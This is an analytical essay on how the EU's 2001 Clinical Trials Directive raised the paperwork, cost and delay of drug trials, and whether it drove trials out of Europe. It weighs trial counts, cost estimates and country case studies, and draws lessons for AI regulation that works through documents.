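# When safety paperwork moves research abroad: what European drug trials can teach AI regulation

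## What must happen before a drug trial can start, and what counts as research moving abroad?

A clinical trial is a study that gives people a medicine, under a plan written in advance, to find out whether the medicine is safe and works. Almost everywhere, someone outside the research team must review that plan before any volunteer takes a dose. The European Union rewrote its version of this requirement in 2001, in Directive 2001/20/EC (the Directive), which member states applied from 2004. According to *The Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles, 2006), lawmakers' aims included less red tape, faster research, harmonised procedures across Europe and better protection for patients. Two years in, academic researchers were complaining of cost and delay. The EU has since replaced the Directive with Regulation 536/2014 (the Regulation), which has applied since January 2022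 and is now being reformed. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because the EU's newer AI rules also work largely through documents that companies must write, keep and hand over.

### From the laboratory to the large trial

A teaching case from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a fictional diabetes drug called lowagliflozin. At the start of the case, the company has almost finished its laboratory work, including the animal studies, and wants to test the drug in healthy volunteers.

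The company is the sponsor, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) defines as whoever takes responsibility for starting the trial, managing it and arranging its funding. Universities, hospitals and charities can be sponsors too. A trial they run outside any company's plan to sell a drug is called an academic trial ("non-commercial" in official texts).

Before anyone takes lowagliflozin, the sponsor writes a protocol, the detailed plan of the study, and assembles a file. For a US trial, the file contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, the protocol and anything already known from human use, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. An ethics committee and a regulator then review the trial. The ethics committee, a panel independent of the researchers, judges whether the trial is acceptable for the people in it, for example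 whether the risk is reasonable and the consent form is honest. The regulator, the government agency responsible for medicines, considers more technical questions, such as whether the animal data support the starting dose. In the EU, regulators are national. When a sponsor plans a trial in several EU countries, one of them, called the reporting member state, leads the shared scientific assessment.

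Lowagliflozin would then go through three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and lasts several months. Researchers adjust the dose and watch how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear. The volunteers are often healthy, though researchers test cancer drugs on cancer patients from the start. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred people who have the disease and lasts from a few months to two years. It produces more safety data and early evidence on whether the drug lowers blood sugar, but it is too small to show this conclusively. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It tests whether the drug benefits the people it is meant for, and rarer side effects tend to appear in this phase.

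The FDA guide also estimates that about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that start phase 1 get through all three phases. Any cost of starting phase 1 therefore falls mostly on drugs that will never earn it back.

The people running the trial must follow good clinical practice throughout. This is an international set of ethical and scientific standards for designing, conducting, recording and reporting trials. Much of it concerns record-keeping. An inspector can examine a trial site's rooms and equipment, but has to rely on records to check that a patient consented or received the right dose on the right day.

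### Authorisation, notification and tacit approval

Countries differ in what the regulator has to do before the first dose.

The EU has an authorisation system, in which work may start only after a regulator approves it. Suppose lowagliflozin's sponsor wants to run phase 2 in Spain, Poland and Denmark. It files one application, proposes one of the three as reporting member state, and waits for a decision from each country. The scientific assessment may take 45 days, with up to 31 more if the assessors have questions. Checking the file and issuing the decision take additional time.

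Australia lets sponsors notify its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), of a drug trial instead of seeking its approval. Under the TGA's *Clinical trial notification (CTN) scheme*, the sponsor submits an online form and pays a fee. The TGA does not evaluate any trial data at that point, and recruitment can begin before it acknowledges the form. An ethics committee and the hospital or other host institution must still approve the trial.

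In the United States, the eCFR's *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), part of the online edition of federal regulations, allows a trial to begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency has imposed a clinical hold. This is a form of tacit approval, since the trial can go ahead if the regulator doesn't object in time. A clinical hold is an order to delay or stop a trial. In phase 1, the grounds for a hold mostly concern danger to participants, such as unreasonable risk, unqualified investigators or too little information to judge the risk. The FDA can impose a hold for a design too poor to meet the study's objectives only in phases 2 and 3. The agency says holds are rare.

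Real laws mix these defaults. US rules require written authorisation for trials that rely on an exception from informed consent. The EU Regulation treats an application as complete if the reporting member state misses its deadline for confirming that the sponsor has filled the gaps in it. The choice of default matters most when an agency is short of staff, because a backlog holds up research under authorisation, while under tacit approval a trial can go ahead before anyone has finished reading the application.

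### What "moving offshore" can mean

Suppose Europe doubles the paperwork for a trial of lowagliflozin. This could cause displacement, meaning any loss of research because of a rule, in several ways. People tend to conflate them when they talk about trials "moving offshore".

If a sponsor runs a study in Melbourne instead of Lyon, the world still gets the result. The drug can still come to Europe, because the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepts foreign trials in applications to sell a medicine, provided that they followed equivalent ethical principles. That condition is a market-access rule, which applies to trials supporting an EU application wherever they were run, whereas the Regulation's trial procedure is a place-of-conduct rule, which covers only trials run in the EU. But when a trial moves abroad, European patients lose early access to the drug, hospitals lose income and regulators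 see less of the work. American officials have the same worry. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, who heads the agency's centre for biological medicines, warns that patients may have to travel abroad to enrol and that the agency's power to oversee safety shrinks when trials leave.

The study may also never happen. An academic trial is more likely to be dropped than moved, because a hospital that wants to compare two doses of an old drug in its own patients cannot take them abroad. Nobody anywhere then learns what the trial would have shown. Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles cite forecasts and early surveys that put the drop in new academic trials at 30–50% after 2004. Even if that figure is right, it does not separate the trials that were abandoned from those that moved elsewhere or changed form.

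Redesign is the hardest outcome to see. Under the Regulation, a study of a medicine is a clinical trial if it meets any one of three conditions:

- the researchers decide each participant's treatment in advance, outside normal practice;
- the doctor decides to prescribe the drug together with the decision to enrol the patient;
- participants undergo tests beyond ordinary care.

A study with none of these features is "non-interventional", and the Regulation does not apply to it. So a team that had planned to assign patients at random to one of two licensed diabetes drugs could instead let doctors prescribe as usual and take the outcomes from medical records. That is cheaper and often respectable, but the evidence is weaker, because if doctors give the newer drug to sicker patients, its results will look worse than they should. US rules similarly exempt a study of a drug already on the market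 from the application if, among other conditions, the study does not significantly raise the risk and the sponsor does not intend it to support a new use or a change in the label. It is difficult to say how often researchers redesign studies to avoid the paperwork, because they file no trial application for studies that fall outside these rules.

Trial registries do not show which outcome occurred, because they list studies that started somewhere, and a trial that moved from Lyon to Melbourne looks like any other Australian trial. Phrases such as "lost trials" can therefore mislead. Clinical Trials Arena's *EU clinical trial target could bring in additional €4bn funding* explains the phrase as studies that have moved out of Europe since 2013, but showing that a study moved requires evidence of where the sponsor first meant to run it.

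An AI company may also release a product late in one region, or never, without moving any research or changing how it develops the product. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 releases of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Relative to the US, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. EU users waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, although developers there could build on the model as soon as American developers could. Such a delay can hurt users, but it isn't evidence that a laboratory left Europe.

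### Counts, shares and approval times

Arguments about whether research has moved abroad use three kinds of figures, which measure different things. The figures below come from *Assessing the clinical trial ecosystem in Europe* (Nedog, 2024), a presentation for EFPIA, the European drug industry's association. They cover company-sponsored trials in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

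| Year | Trial starts in the EEA | Trial starts worldwide | EEA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,287 | 5,802 | 22% |
| 2018 | 1,400 | 7,703 | 18% |
| 2022 | 1,396 | 9,265 | 15% |
| 2023 | 997 | 7,990 | 12% |

Companies started 8% more trials in Europe in 2022 than in 2013, but Europe's share of the world total fell by about a third. Europe did not keep pace with the rest of the world, even though companies were not starting fewer trials there. If the world total had stayed at its 2013 level, the 1,396 European starts in 2022 would have made up 24% of it. In 2023, European starts fell by 29%, about twice the percentage fall in the world total. Those figures may change, because IQVIA's *Assessing the clinical trial ecosystem in Europe* (2024), the full report behind the presentation, warns that registries are most likely to revise their most recent year.

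Europe's share of trials also depends on which trials are counted and how. Company-sponsored trial starts in China nearly doubled from 727 in 2018 to 1,412 in 2023, and trials run solely in China account for most of that growth. Europe probably would not have hosted a study meant only to win approval in China. Among company trials that span several countries, Europe's share fell from 25% in 2013 to 19% in 2023, a much gentler decline than the one in the table. Another way to measure share is by "country uses", which count a trial with sites in five European countries five times, while the table counts it once. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) gives Western Europe 27% of the world's country uses in 2025, more than any other region.

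Approval times measure how long sponsors wait after applying, so they leave out sponsors who expected a long wait and never applied. A country could therefore have short approval times while hosting fewer and fewer trials. The figures also depend on when the clock starts and stops. *The EU's Biotech Act (Part 2)* (Thacker, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU procedure for a multinational trial can take 106 days, against 30 in the United States. The EU's own target covers a longer period, from the application to the start of recruitment. According to the EMA's *EU tracks progress towards 2030 clinical trial targets* (2026), 40.5% of trials began recruiting within 200 days of the application in early 2026, and the aim is 66% by 2030. The EU also aims to add 500 multinational trials over five years, on top of a baseline that the EMA puts at about 900 a year, and it could meet either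 target while missing the other.

Fast approval does not guarantee a fast trial. IQVIA found that approval times were not the greatest difference between Europe and the United States and pointed to the time it takes to recruit patients, though its timing data come from trials it conducted itself. According to the FDA article, phase 1 can take up to two years in the United States, despite the 30-day rule, compared with nine months in China. The article attributes this to preparation before filing, and then to ethics review, contracts with trial sites and enrolment.

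### The question for AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. The company that trains it on enormous quantities of data cannot fully predict what it will be able to do, so testers run model evaluations, which are structured tests for dangerous capabilities, dangerous behaviour or weak safeguards. They might check whether the model can break into a computer network, or whether a user can persuade it to help with a weapon after it refuses. These evaluations only partly resemble drug trials, because they often have no human participants and a dangerous model might harm people who have never used it. But the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report incidents, and a regulator will judge much of that work from written accounts.

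Documents can protect people. Writing a protocol may force a sponsor to notice that the starting dose is too high, and a reviewer may catch what the sponsor missed. But the FDA article also describes sponsors who are unsure what the agency needs and fear a clinical hold, so they routinely send more data than phase 1 calls for, which delays the trial. To show that rules that work mainly through documents displace research without adding safety, researchers would need to prove separately that the documents displaced research and that they did not make the people they were meant to protect any safer.

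## What did the 2001 EU law require, and where did the delay and cost come from?

The opening paragraphs of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/20/EC* (2001) set out aims to protect participants and to simplify national rules, whose differences were delaying studies that ran in several countries. The Directive gave every country a similar procedure but left each to run it separately, which led to much of the later cost and delay.

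### What a sponsor had to do

Suppose that in 2006 the sponsor of lowagliflozin, the fictional diabetes drug, wanted to run a phase 2 trial in eight EU countries.

A trial needed a favourable opinion from an ethics committee in each country where it would run. The committee looked at the trial's design, its risks and benefits, the investigators and their facilities, the consent forms and the compensation arrangements. It had up to 60 days, and it could pause that period once to ask for more information. A country with several committees still had to produce a single opinion.

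The sponsor also had to ask each country's regulator for authorisation, which it could do while applying to the ethics committee. For most drugs, the trial counted as authorised if the regulator raised no objection within 60 days. Gene and cell therapies needed written authorisation, and countries could require it for some other drugs, such as biological ones. If the regulator objected, the sponsor could revise its request once. The ethics committee always had to approve the trial explicitly, so the committee could block it by failing to answer.

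Whoever made or imported the trial drug needed a manufacturing authorisation, and a "qualified person" had to certify every batch. Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles point out that before the Directive, trial drugs could come from facilities without extensive manufacturing controls. The sponsor normally had to supply the drug free of charge. It also needed insurance or indemnity to cover its own liability and the investigators'.

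From the first dose, the sponsor had to report any serious reaction that the drug might have caused and that the product information did not predict. It had 15 days to do so, or seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The sponsor had to send the report to the ethics committee and to the regulator of every country in the trial, and inform all the investigators. Once a year, it also had to send regulators and ethics committees a list of all suspected serious reactions and a report on participants' safety.

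To make a substantial change to the protocol, the sponsor needed a new ethics opinion, which could take 35 days, and could proceed only if the regulators did not object. The law set no deadline for the regulators to object. In an emergency, the sponsor could protect participants first and inform the authorities afterwards.

### What was new in Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany had used a notification system. Under the Directive, sponsors there had to request authorisation and then wait. For an ordinary drug, the trial could still go ahead if the regulator did not respond. But the regulator could now stop a trial before it began, and sponsors had to prepare an application that would pass its review.

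Before the Directive, the United Kingdom exempted trials in healthy volunteers from the regulator's approval. The Directive has no such exemption, and its definition of a clinical trial covers any investigation in humans of how the body absorbs, distributes and excretes a drug, which many phase 1 trials study. British phase 1 units therefore had to start filing applications for these trials.

The industry association EFPIA complained that the Directive had added constraints in countries that previously had few or none, without delivering the common system that was supposed to make up for them. A common system was lacking partly because the Directive let countries keep national protections that went further than its own, as long as these fitted its procedures and deadlines, and because each country wrote its own law to put the Directive into effect.

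### One trial, many procedures

Sponsors had to file in every country where they wanted to run a trial, usually separately with the regulator and the ethics committee. According to the European Commission's *Impact assessment report on the revision of the "Clinical Trials Directive" 2001/20/EC* (2012), sponsors applied to run 4,400 trials in the EU in 2010, which required nearly 10,000 national applications. A cancer patients' coalition told the Commission that the sponsor of one trial with 280 sites had to submit 100,000 copied pages. As Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles explain, a US sponsor prepared one dossier for a new drug and submitted later protocols as amendments to it, whereas in the EU each protocol needed its own dossier in each country.

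Based on responses to its consultations, the Commission estimated that national regulators gave differing feedback in about 80% of multinational trials. They usually all approved the trial, but they asked different questions and set different conditions. A sponsor needs to use the same protocol in every country for the data to be comparable. If Poland's regulator asked for a change, the sponsor could therefore have to amend the protocol in Spain too, where the regulator had already approved the original version. The drug industry group EFPIA called this a "chain reaction".

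The final decisions may not have agreed as often as the Commission thought. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Functioning of the ‘Clinical Trials Directive’ 2001/20/EC* (2010) summarises 106 responses to an earlier consultation. Many respondents argued that outright disagreements looked rare only because sponsors withdrew applications that were heading for refusal.

Countries also disagreed about which amendments counted as substantial. Most countries counted the addition of a new hospital, which happens often in a large trial. Sponsors could not easily prepare a different set for each country, so they tended to send every amendment to every country.

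Safety reports multiplied in a similar way. According to the European Commission's annexes to the 2012 assessment, sponsors filed about 250,000 reports a year on about 35,000 unexpected serious reactions, or roughly seven for each reaction. In 2010 the British regulator received reports of 1,777 such reactions in the United Kingdom and 18,185 abroad. A regulator has good reason to track deaths abroad if the same drug is in use at home, but sponsors had to send the same information to many bodies, in formats that varied by country. Many respondents in 2010 thought it useless to send individual reports to ethics committees.

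Academic sponsors had particular difficulty with the rule that one sponsor must take legal responsibility for the whole trial. A drug company with offices across Europe could do this fairly easily, but a university hospital in Lyon that wanted to work with colleagues in Warsaw had to answer for what happened in a Polish hospital, under Polish liability law. Some respondents wanted hospitals in different countries to share the role. Others thought that having one sponsor kept the protocol intact and made accountability clear. Several suspected that the debate had confused who answers to the regulator with who compensates an injured patient. If they were right, better insurance would have solved much of the problem without weakening the rule.

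The Directive also imposed much the same duties on a trial of an old drug as on a trial of a new one. The Commission's example is a trial that randomly assigns patients to one of two medicines, each used as approved, and adds a few blood pressure readings. The patients would have received one of the two drugs anyway, so the Commission saw no additional risk. The sponsor could use simpler labels and a simpler dossier, but it still had to pay for insurance and write the annual safety report. Trials that systematically departed from the approved use, for example by testing a different dose, did not qualify for even those concessions.

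The duty to supply drugs free of charge could also be expensive in such trials. In cancer and HIV research, which tests drug combinations, the sponsor might have to pay for established medicines that patients' health insurance would otherwise have covered. Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles found that Italy, Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands had arranged for public money to cover these costs in academic trials.

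### Eight regulators and one start date

Separate reviews can delay a trial even if each country works at a reasonable pace. Suppose that each of the eight countries in the lowagliflozin trial has a 20% chance of raising an objection that forces a change, and that each decides independently. The chance that no country objects is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the sponsor has about an 83% chance of meeting at least one objection.

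Suppose that a country takes 60 days if it has no objection and 100 days if it has one, and that the average wait in any one country is 68 days. A sponsor that wants to start in all eight countries together under one protocol has to wait for the slowest. That takes 100 days in 83% of cases, so the sponsor's average wait is 93 days. Regulators' reports of a 68-day average and sponsors' complaints of more than 90 days could therefore both be accurate.

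However, objections are unlikely to be fully independent. Most regulators should notice if the starting dose is too high, for example. If all eight always objected to the same trials for the same reasons, the chance of an objection would fall to 20% and the average wait to 68 days. For an intermediate case, suppose one trial in ten has a flaw that all eight regulators spot, and local concerns raise each country's total objection rate to 20%. The chance of at least one objection is then about 65%. Shared objections are also easier to resolve because one revision satisfies everyone, whereas purely local objections may require conflicting changes and send the protocol back to countries that had already agreed.

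The sponsor can avoid some of the wait by starting in the countries that approve first. The first patient then enrols early, but the trial still finishes late if it needs patients from all eight countries. Some sponsors planned staggered starts for their own reasons.

Most trials did not face this problem, because 76% of those planned in 2010 were to run in a single EU country. Only 268, or about 6%, involved eight or more. Under the same assumptions, a trial in two countries has a 36% chance of at least one objection. But the multinational trials were larger and accounted for about 67% of all participants. The 20% in the example is also low if it includes every query, since sponsors and other stakeholders estimated that regulators asked for more information or objected in about 80% of applications.

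### How the Commission counted the cost

The best-known figures in the 2012 assessment come from a study called ICREL, which the Commission funded. It compared 2003, the last full year before the Directive applied, with 2007, and found that:

- companies needed 107% more staff to handle the authorisation of trials;
- academic sponsors' administrative costs rose by 98%;
- companies' insurance costs rose by 800%, to nine times the earlier level;
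- the average time from the final protocol to the first patient rose by 90%, to 152 days, which implies about 80 days in 2003.

These figures come largely from surveys. The European Forum for Good Clinical Practice's *Impact on Clinical Research of European Legislation* (2009), the study's final report, lists the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer as a partner, and that organisation itself runs trials under these rules. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation doubted the results because few organisations had answered the surveys, while others thought the study understated the damage. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the Directive's effects from those of other changes between 2003 and 2007, such as more complicated trials.

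The 152-day figure comes from the survey of companies and should be read with particular caution. If the ethics committee and the regulator worked in parallel and each used its full 60 days, 92 days remain. Sponsors probably spent some of these preparing files and answering questions while the review clock was paused, and that delay was due to the Directive. But they also had to sign contracts with hospitals, ship the drug and find a first patient, and many respondents told the Commission in 2010 that delays were not necessarily due to the law.

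The European Commission calculated the yearly cost of paperwork by multiplying its estimate of the number of filings by the hours each one took, at €60 an hour.

| Type of filing | Filings a year | Hours each | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications to ethics committees | 97,630 | 32 | €187m |
| Substantial amendments | 81,000 | 10 | €49m |
| Reports of unexpected serious reactions | 285,409 | 1.5 | €26m |
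| Applications to regulators | 9,763 | 40 | €23m |
| Answers to reviewers' questions | 15,620 | 16 | €15m |
| Annual safety reports and end-of-trial notices | 78,104 | 0.5–1.5 | €6m |
| **Total** | | | **€306m** |

The number of applications to regulators comes from the EU's trial database and is reliable. The hourly rate comes from a federation of contract research companies, and the hours come mainly from sponsors and industry groups. The Commission checked these inputs with stakeholders, but that largely meant asking the same kinds of organisation again.

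The largest row rests on the Commission's weak assumption that national applications went to an average of ten ethics committees each, and that each filing took 32 hours. Italy had 264 committees and Spain 136, so ten may have been too few for a big trial there. But eight of the 27 countries in the Commission's list had only one committee. With one ethics filing per application instead of ten, the total falls from €306 million to about €137 million. The drug company Roche told the Commission that an application took 101 hours for a trial in one country and 159 hours for a trial in three. The Commission's assumptions imply 360 hours for each country, far more than Roche reported, though Roche may have left out some of the ethics filings.

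The same assumption affects the Commission's estimate that a single filing point for the whole EU would cut the €306 million to €45.5 million. Most of that saving would come from ethics filings that nobody had counted.

Writing the annual safety reports cost €148 million a year, not counting the cost of submitting them. That covered about 7,700 reports at 320 hours each, and was about twice the cost of insurance. Some respondents wondered who read the reports, since they heard little back from regulators or ethics committees.

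The Commission assumed an insurance premium of €50 a year for each of 1.5 million participants, or €75 million a year in total. It estimated that 0.025% of participants successfully claimed compensation, typically €3,000–6,000. On those figures, injured participants would have received one or two million euros a year. One Dutch insurer granted 14 claims in nine years and paid out €43,000 on a policy that cost about €235,000. This makes the insurance look like poor value, although a few years of claims from a handful of countries are weak evidence about the rare disasters that insurance is partly meant to cover. Premiums rose ninefold, but insurance was still about 0.3% of total spending on trials, which the Commission put at about €22.9 billion a year.

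The largest and least certain figure in the Commission's assessment is €2.2 billion a year for the Directive's other compliance costs, including insurance, fees and the preparation of trial drugs. The Commission reached this figure by assuming, after discussions with sponsors, that regulation caused about 10% of all spending on trials. The total spending was also an estimate, and the calculation contains a mistake. It uses 60% as the share of the industry's research budget spent on clinical trials, but the share given in the text is 68%.

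The assessment also gives a rough idea of what it cost to treat old and new drugs alike. Sponsors spent a total of €223 million on trial insurance and annual safety reports. They would have saved about €34 million of that if tests of approved drugs in their approved use had been exempt from both requirements. For a hospital with a small research budget, this expense could decide whether a trial went ahead, but it was a modest part of the overall cost.

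Sponsors are probably right that the work increased, because the law clearly required them to file in each country, and patients' groups and national governments made similar complaints. The size of the increase is much less certain. Sponsors wanted a lighter law, so they had a reason to give high estimates, and 82 of the 106 responses to the 2010 consultation came from industry, hospitals, investigators or academic sponsors.

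### Where the days went in Italy

Researchers at the National Cancer Institute in Naples recorded the dates in the approval process as they tried to open five academic cancer trials across Italy (De Feo, Signoriello and colleagues, 2010, *Time Spent for Activation of Non-Profit Studies in Oncology in Italy*). Between March 2007 and October 2009 they submitted 202 applications to the ethics committees of 107 hospitals and other centres. In every case, an investigator at the centre had already said they wanted to take part.

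The median time to an ethics opinion was 2.9 months, and committees gave only 37% of their opinions within the legal limit of two months. After a favourable opinion, the institute and the hospital still had to sign an administrative agreement. This step took longer than the ethical review, with a median of 3.6 months for applications from the first part of the study and 3.8 months for later ones.

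By the end of January 2010, 115 of the 202 applications had succeeded. Committees rejected only about 6%. In roughly a quarter of cases the committee had not replied, although some of the most recent applications may have received an answer later. Another 27 applications had a favourable opinion but no signed agreement. The EU deadline did not help an investigator whose committee ignored it, because the trial could not start at that hospital without the committee's opinion.

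In July 2008 Italy introduced a standard application form and limited the number of paper copies that a committee could demand. An earlier survey of 134 Italian committees, cited by De Feo and colleagues, had found that they wanted between 6 and 249 copies for a single trial. After the change, the median time to an opinion fell from 4.1 to 2.4 months. But the researchers found no improvement among the committees that handled applications both before and after it. The apparent gain came from comparing different committees, so the new rules may have contributed little to it.

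The study has no data from before the Directive, so it cannot show how much delay the law added. It also covers only one coordinating centre, in a country with an unusually large number of ethics committees. But it does show that much of the wait in these trials came from hospital administration. The Directive set no deadline for signing the agreements, and a faster ethics committee or regulator would not have shortened that part of the wait.

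## Did the law drive trials out of Europe?

Delay and cost gave sponsors reasons to leave Europe or give up, but only a count of trials can show how many did. *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) contains the most detailed count. Markus Hartmann, an independent regulatory consultant in Germany who had no outside funding for the work, tracked applications to run drug trials in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom from 2001, when the EU passed the Directive, to 2009. Each of these countries authorised more than 500 trials a year on average.

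### Six countries before and after

Hartmann fitted a straight line through each country's nine yearly totals to estimate its average growth. Because countries changed their laws at different times, with France and the Netherlands about two years late, Hartmann also compared each country's mean yearly total for the three years before its change with the mean for the three years after.

| Country | Average yearly growth, all trials, 2001–2009 | Company trials a year, before → after | Academic trials a year, before → after |
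|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | +5.0% | 433 → 479 | 153 → 260 |
| Spain | +2.5% | 446 → 556 | 130 → 104 |
| Netherlands | −1.9% | 405 → 351 | 292 → 246 |
| Germany | −2.3% | 1,300 → 1,170 | 197 → 259 |
| France | −3.0% | 885 → 727 | 310 → 247 |
| United Kingdom | −5.3% | 656 → 576 | 592 → 256 |

These figures don't fit a general move of trials out of Europe. Applications rose in two countries and fell in four, and the German fall was not statistically significant. Hartmann also split the trials by phase, as far as the records allowed, and found no phase in which trials were leaving the EU or moving from one part of it to another.

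The British fall is by far the largest, and about four-fifths of it came from academic sponsors. Their applications dropped by 57%, compared with only 12% for companies under the same Directive. Academic sponsors were probably more sensitive to the new costs. But British trial numbers had started falling before the Directive applied in May 2004, and the National Health Service was changing its own rules in the same years. It reorganised its ethics committees, and many of its regional trusts set up scientific committees that added another round of approval. Hartmann thinks these national problems made the effect of the Directive worse, but the figures don't show how much of the fall each caused.

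The British figures also leave out phase 1. Trials in healthy volunteers used to be exempt, so there is no earlier count to compare with the 301 phase 1 applications a year that came afterwards. Hartmann assumes that British phase 1 research shrank a lot, which may be right, but these figures can't confirm it.

Germany's trial count included more kinds of study after August 2004. Until then, researchers did not have to notify the regulator of some studies that barely departed from ordinary treatment, but afterwards many of these needed authorisation. Hartmann estimates that including them would have raised the German totals for 2001–2004 by 10–20%. If so, German trials fell by about 13–21%, rather than the 5% calculated from the raw means. The apparent rise in German academic trials may partly reflect the same change, and the "before" figure for them seems to be an estimate anyway.

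German sponsors clearly expected the new law to burden them. In the spring and early summer of 2004, they rushed to file notifications under the old rules. This rush is better evidence of what sponsors thought of the Directive than most of the surveys, because they acted on their opinion. It also makes 2004 a bad baseline year.

Relocation should show up first in company phase 1 trials, since they usually run at one site and often don't need patients. Phase 1 applications of all kinds fell from 462 to 340 a year in Germany and from 288 to 221 in France. They hardly changed in Spain and rose from 9 to 21 in Italy. Some of the missing German and French trials may well have gone abroad, but Hartmann had no data on where sponsors went.

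Sponsors applied in each country separately, so when a sponsor drops Britain from an eight-country trial, the number of British applications falls by one even though the trial goes ahead. Hartmann also warns against adding the six countries' applications together, because a trial run in several of them would be counted more than once.

Neither the Commission nor the EMA had EU-wide trial counts from before May 2004, which would have partly answered the question. After the law came in, the number of new trials in the EU's database rose from 3,969 in 2005 to 5,028 in 2007, then fell to 4,491 in 2009. The ICREL researchers collected figures from national regulators and found that company applications rose by 10.5% between 2003 and 2007, while academic applications fell by about 26%, a change that was not statistically significant. There is therefore little sign that companies moved their trials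 out of Europe in the Directive's first years.

When the Commission later proposed to replace the Directive, it claimed that trial numbers had fallen by 25%. In *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* (2022), the oncologist Wolfgang Berdel checked this claim against statistics from Germany's two drug regulators. He found a small decline at one and rising numbers at the other, which handles biological drugs. His concern was that companies now ran the vast majority of the trials.

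### Why Italy went the other way

Academic trials in Italy rose by 70% under the same Directive. Since 2003 the Italian government had been adding its own measures. It recognised academic sponsors as a separate legal category, waived the fees that ethics committees and the regulator charged them, and arranged for public money to cover trial drugs. A special decree relaxed some rules for trials that compare ways of using treatments. The government also imposed a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional budgets to fund independent drug research.

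Italy's fee waivers probably mattered least. *Facing the Challenges of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (van Vyve and Meunier, 2008) puts the highest fees for academic sponsors at €2,500 for an ethics committee and €4,000 for a regulator, which is small beside the cost of a trial. It lists France and the Netherlands among the countries that also waived fees, yet academic trials fell by 20% in France and 16% in the Netherlands. Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles (2006) reported that the Netherlands also had a scheme to cover drug costs. The levy and the special decree are therefore the most likely explanations for Italy's different path, though six countries are too few to be sure. Italy also started with the fewest trials per head of the six, so it had more room to grow.

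Hartmann attributes the growth of academic research in Italy partly to faster approval. This is hard to reconcile with the long waits that the cancer researchers in Naples recorded. Academic research seems to have grown despite such waits because it had funding.

In July 2009 another Italian decree set minimum requirements for the insurance that covers trial participants. Hospitals and universities had to extend their policies or buy new ones, and many began to limit the number of trials their staff could start. The number of academic trials fell that year, after eight years of growth. This is only one year's figure, and the decree could have affected only part of that year. Still, it fits the rest of Hartmann's evidence that academic sponsors respond strongly to costs that a drug company would hardly notice.

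### Where the cancer figures come from

Critics of the Directive often quote more dramatic numbers. *Low-risk trials for children and pregnant women threatened by unnecessary strict regulations* (Knaapen, Ploem and colleagues, 2020) reports that after the Directive, the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer, a large independent research network, saw its trial costs rise by 85% and its number of new trials fall by 63%. The figures come from a 2006 editorial by Hemminki and Kellokumpu-Lehtinen in the medical journal *BMJ*. The press release for that editorial, Newswise's *Harmful impact of EU clinical trials directive*, reports that new trials fell from 19 in 2004 to 7 in 2005 and that a third fewer patients enrolled.

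*The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* (McMahon, Conway and colleagues, 2009) reports that the network started 38 new trials in 2001. The number of new trials had therefore already halved by 2004, although the Directive applied for only eight months of that year. Researchers may have started fewer trials because they knew the law was coming, but the network could also have had other troubles.

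The drop from 19 to 7 is probably not just chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. But if the network's researchers hurried to start trials before the deadline, as German sponsors did, some of the trials missing from 2005 had begun in 2004. Comparing only the year before a deadline with the year after it tends to exaggerate a law's effect.

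The 85% rise in costs is harder to check because the release doesn't give the underlying figures. Another of its figures looks wrong, or at least mislabelled. According to the release, insurance costs doubled from €70 million to €140 million. That can hardly be one network's bill, because the Commission later estimated insurance costs of about €75 million a year for all trials in the EU combined.

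van Vyve and Meunier wrote their article on behalf of the network. They report that its insurance costs grew about fivefold between 1996 and 2006, but most of that decade came before the Directive applied. The headquarters budget had also grown sixfold and the staff had tripled, while the numbers of new trials and patients fell. The two authors blame national versions of the Directive for much of this. They wanted the law changed, so it is notable that they also credit it with reducing the number of scientifically weak trials and of studies that duplicated one another. If they are right, a few of the lost trials were no great loss.

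Reports from Helsinki have a similar timing problem, because their counts start before the law applied. The 2006 editorial reported 120 approved cancer trial applications there in 2002 and 70 in 2005. Berdel cites a fall in academic drug trials from 20 to 5 between 2003 and 2005 at the ethics committee that reviews the city's cancer trials. Both declines are steep and fit the complaints of academic researchers, but they come from only one city.

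McMahon and colleagues repeat an early estimate, from the end of 2005, of an even larger decline, in which the academic share of European trials fell from 40% to 14%. If companies ran 60 of every 100 trials at first and kept running 60, the number of academic trials would have to fall from 40 to about 10, or by three-quarters, to produce that change. None of Hartmann's six countries came close to that, and even Britain lost only 57%. The early estimate probably overstated the fall by a lot, or it came from unusual institutions.

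### German childhood cancer and the move to registries

The figures for childhood cancer in Germany cover a longer period. Klingebiel, Jürgens and colleagues (2020), in *Register und Studien in der Gesellschaft für Pädiatrische Onkologie und Hämatologie (GPOH)*, surveyed the people who led studies for the German society of childhood cancer specialists. The society had 33 open treatment optimisation studies in 2002 and two in 2017. These studies test how best to use existing treatments, for example whether a shorter course of chemotherapy works as well as a longer one. Drug companies have little reason to pay for such research.

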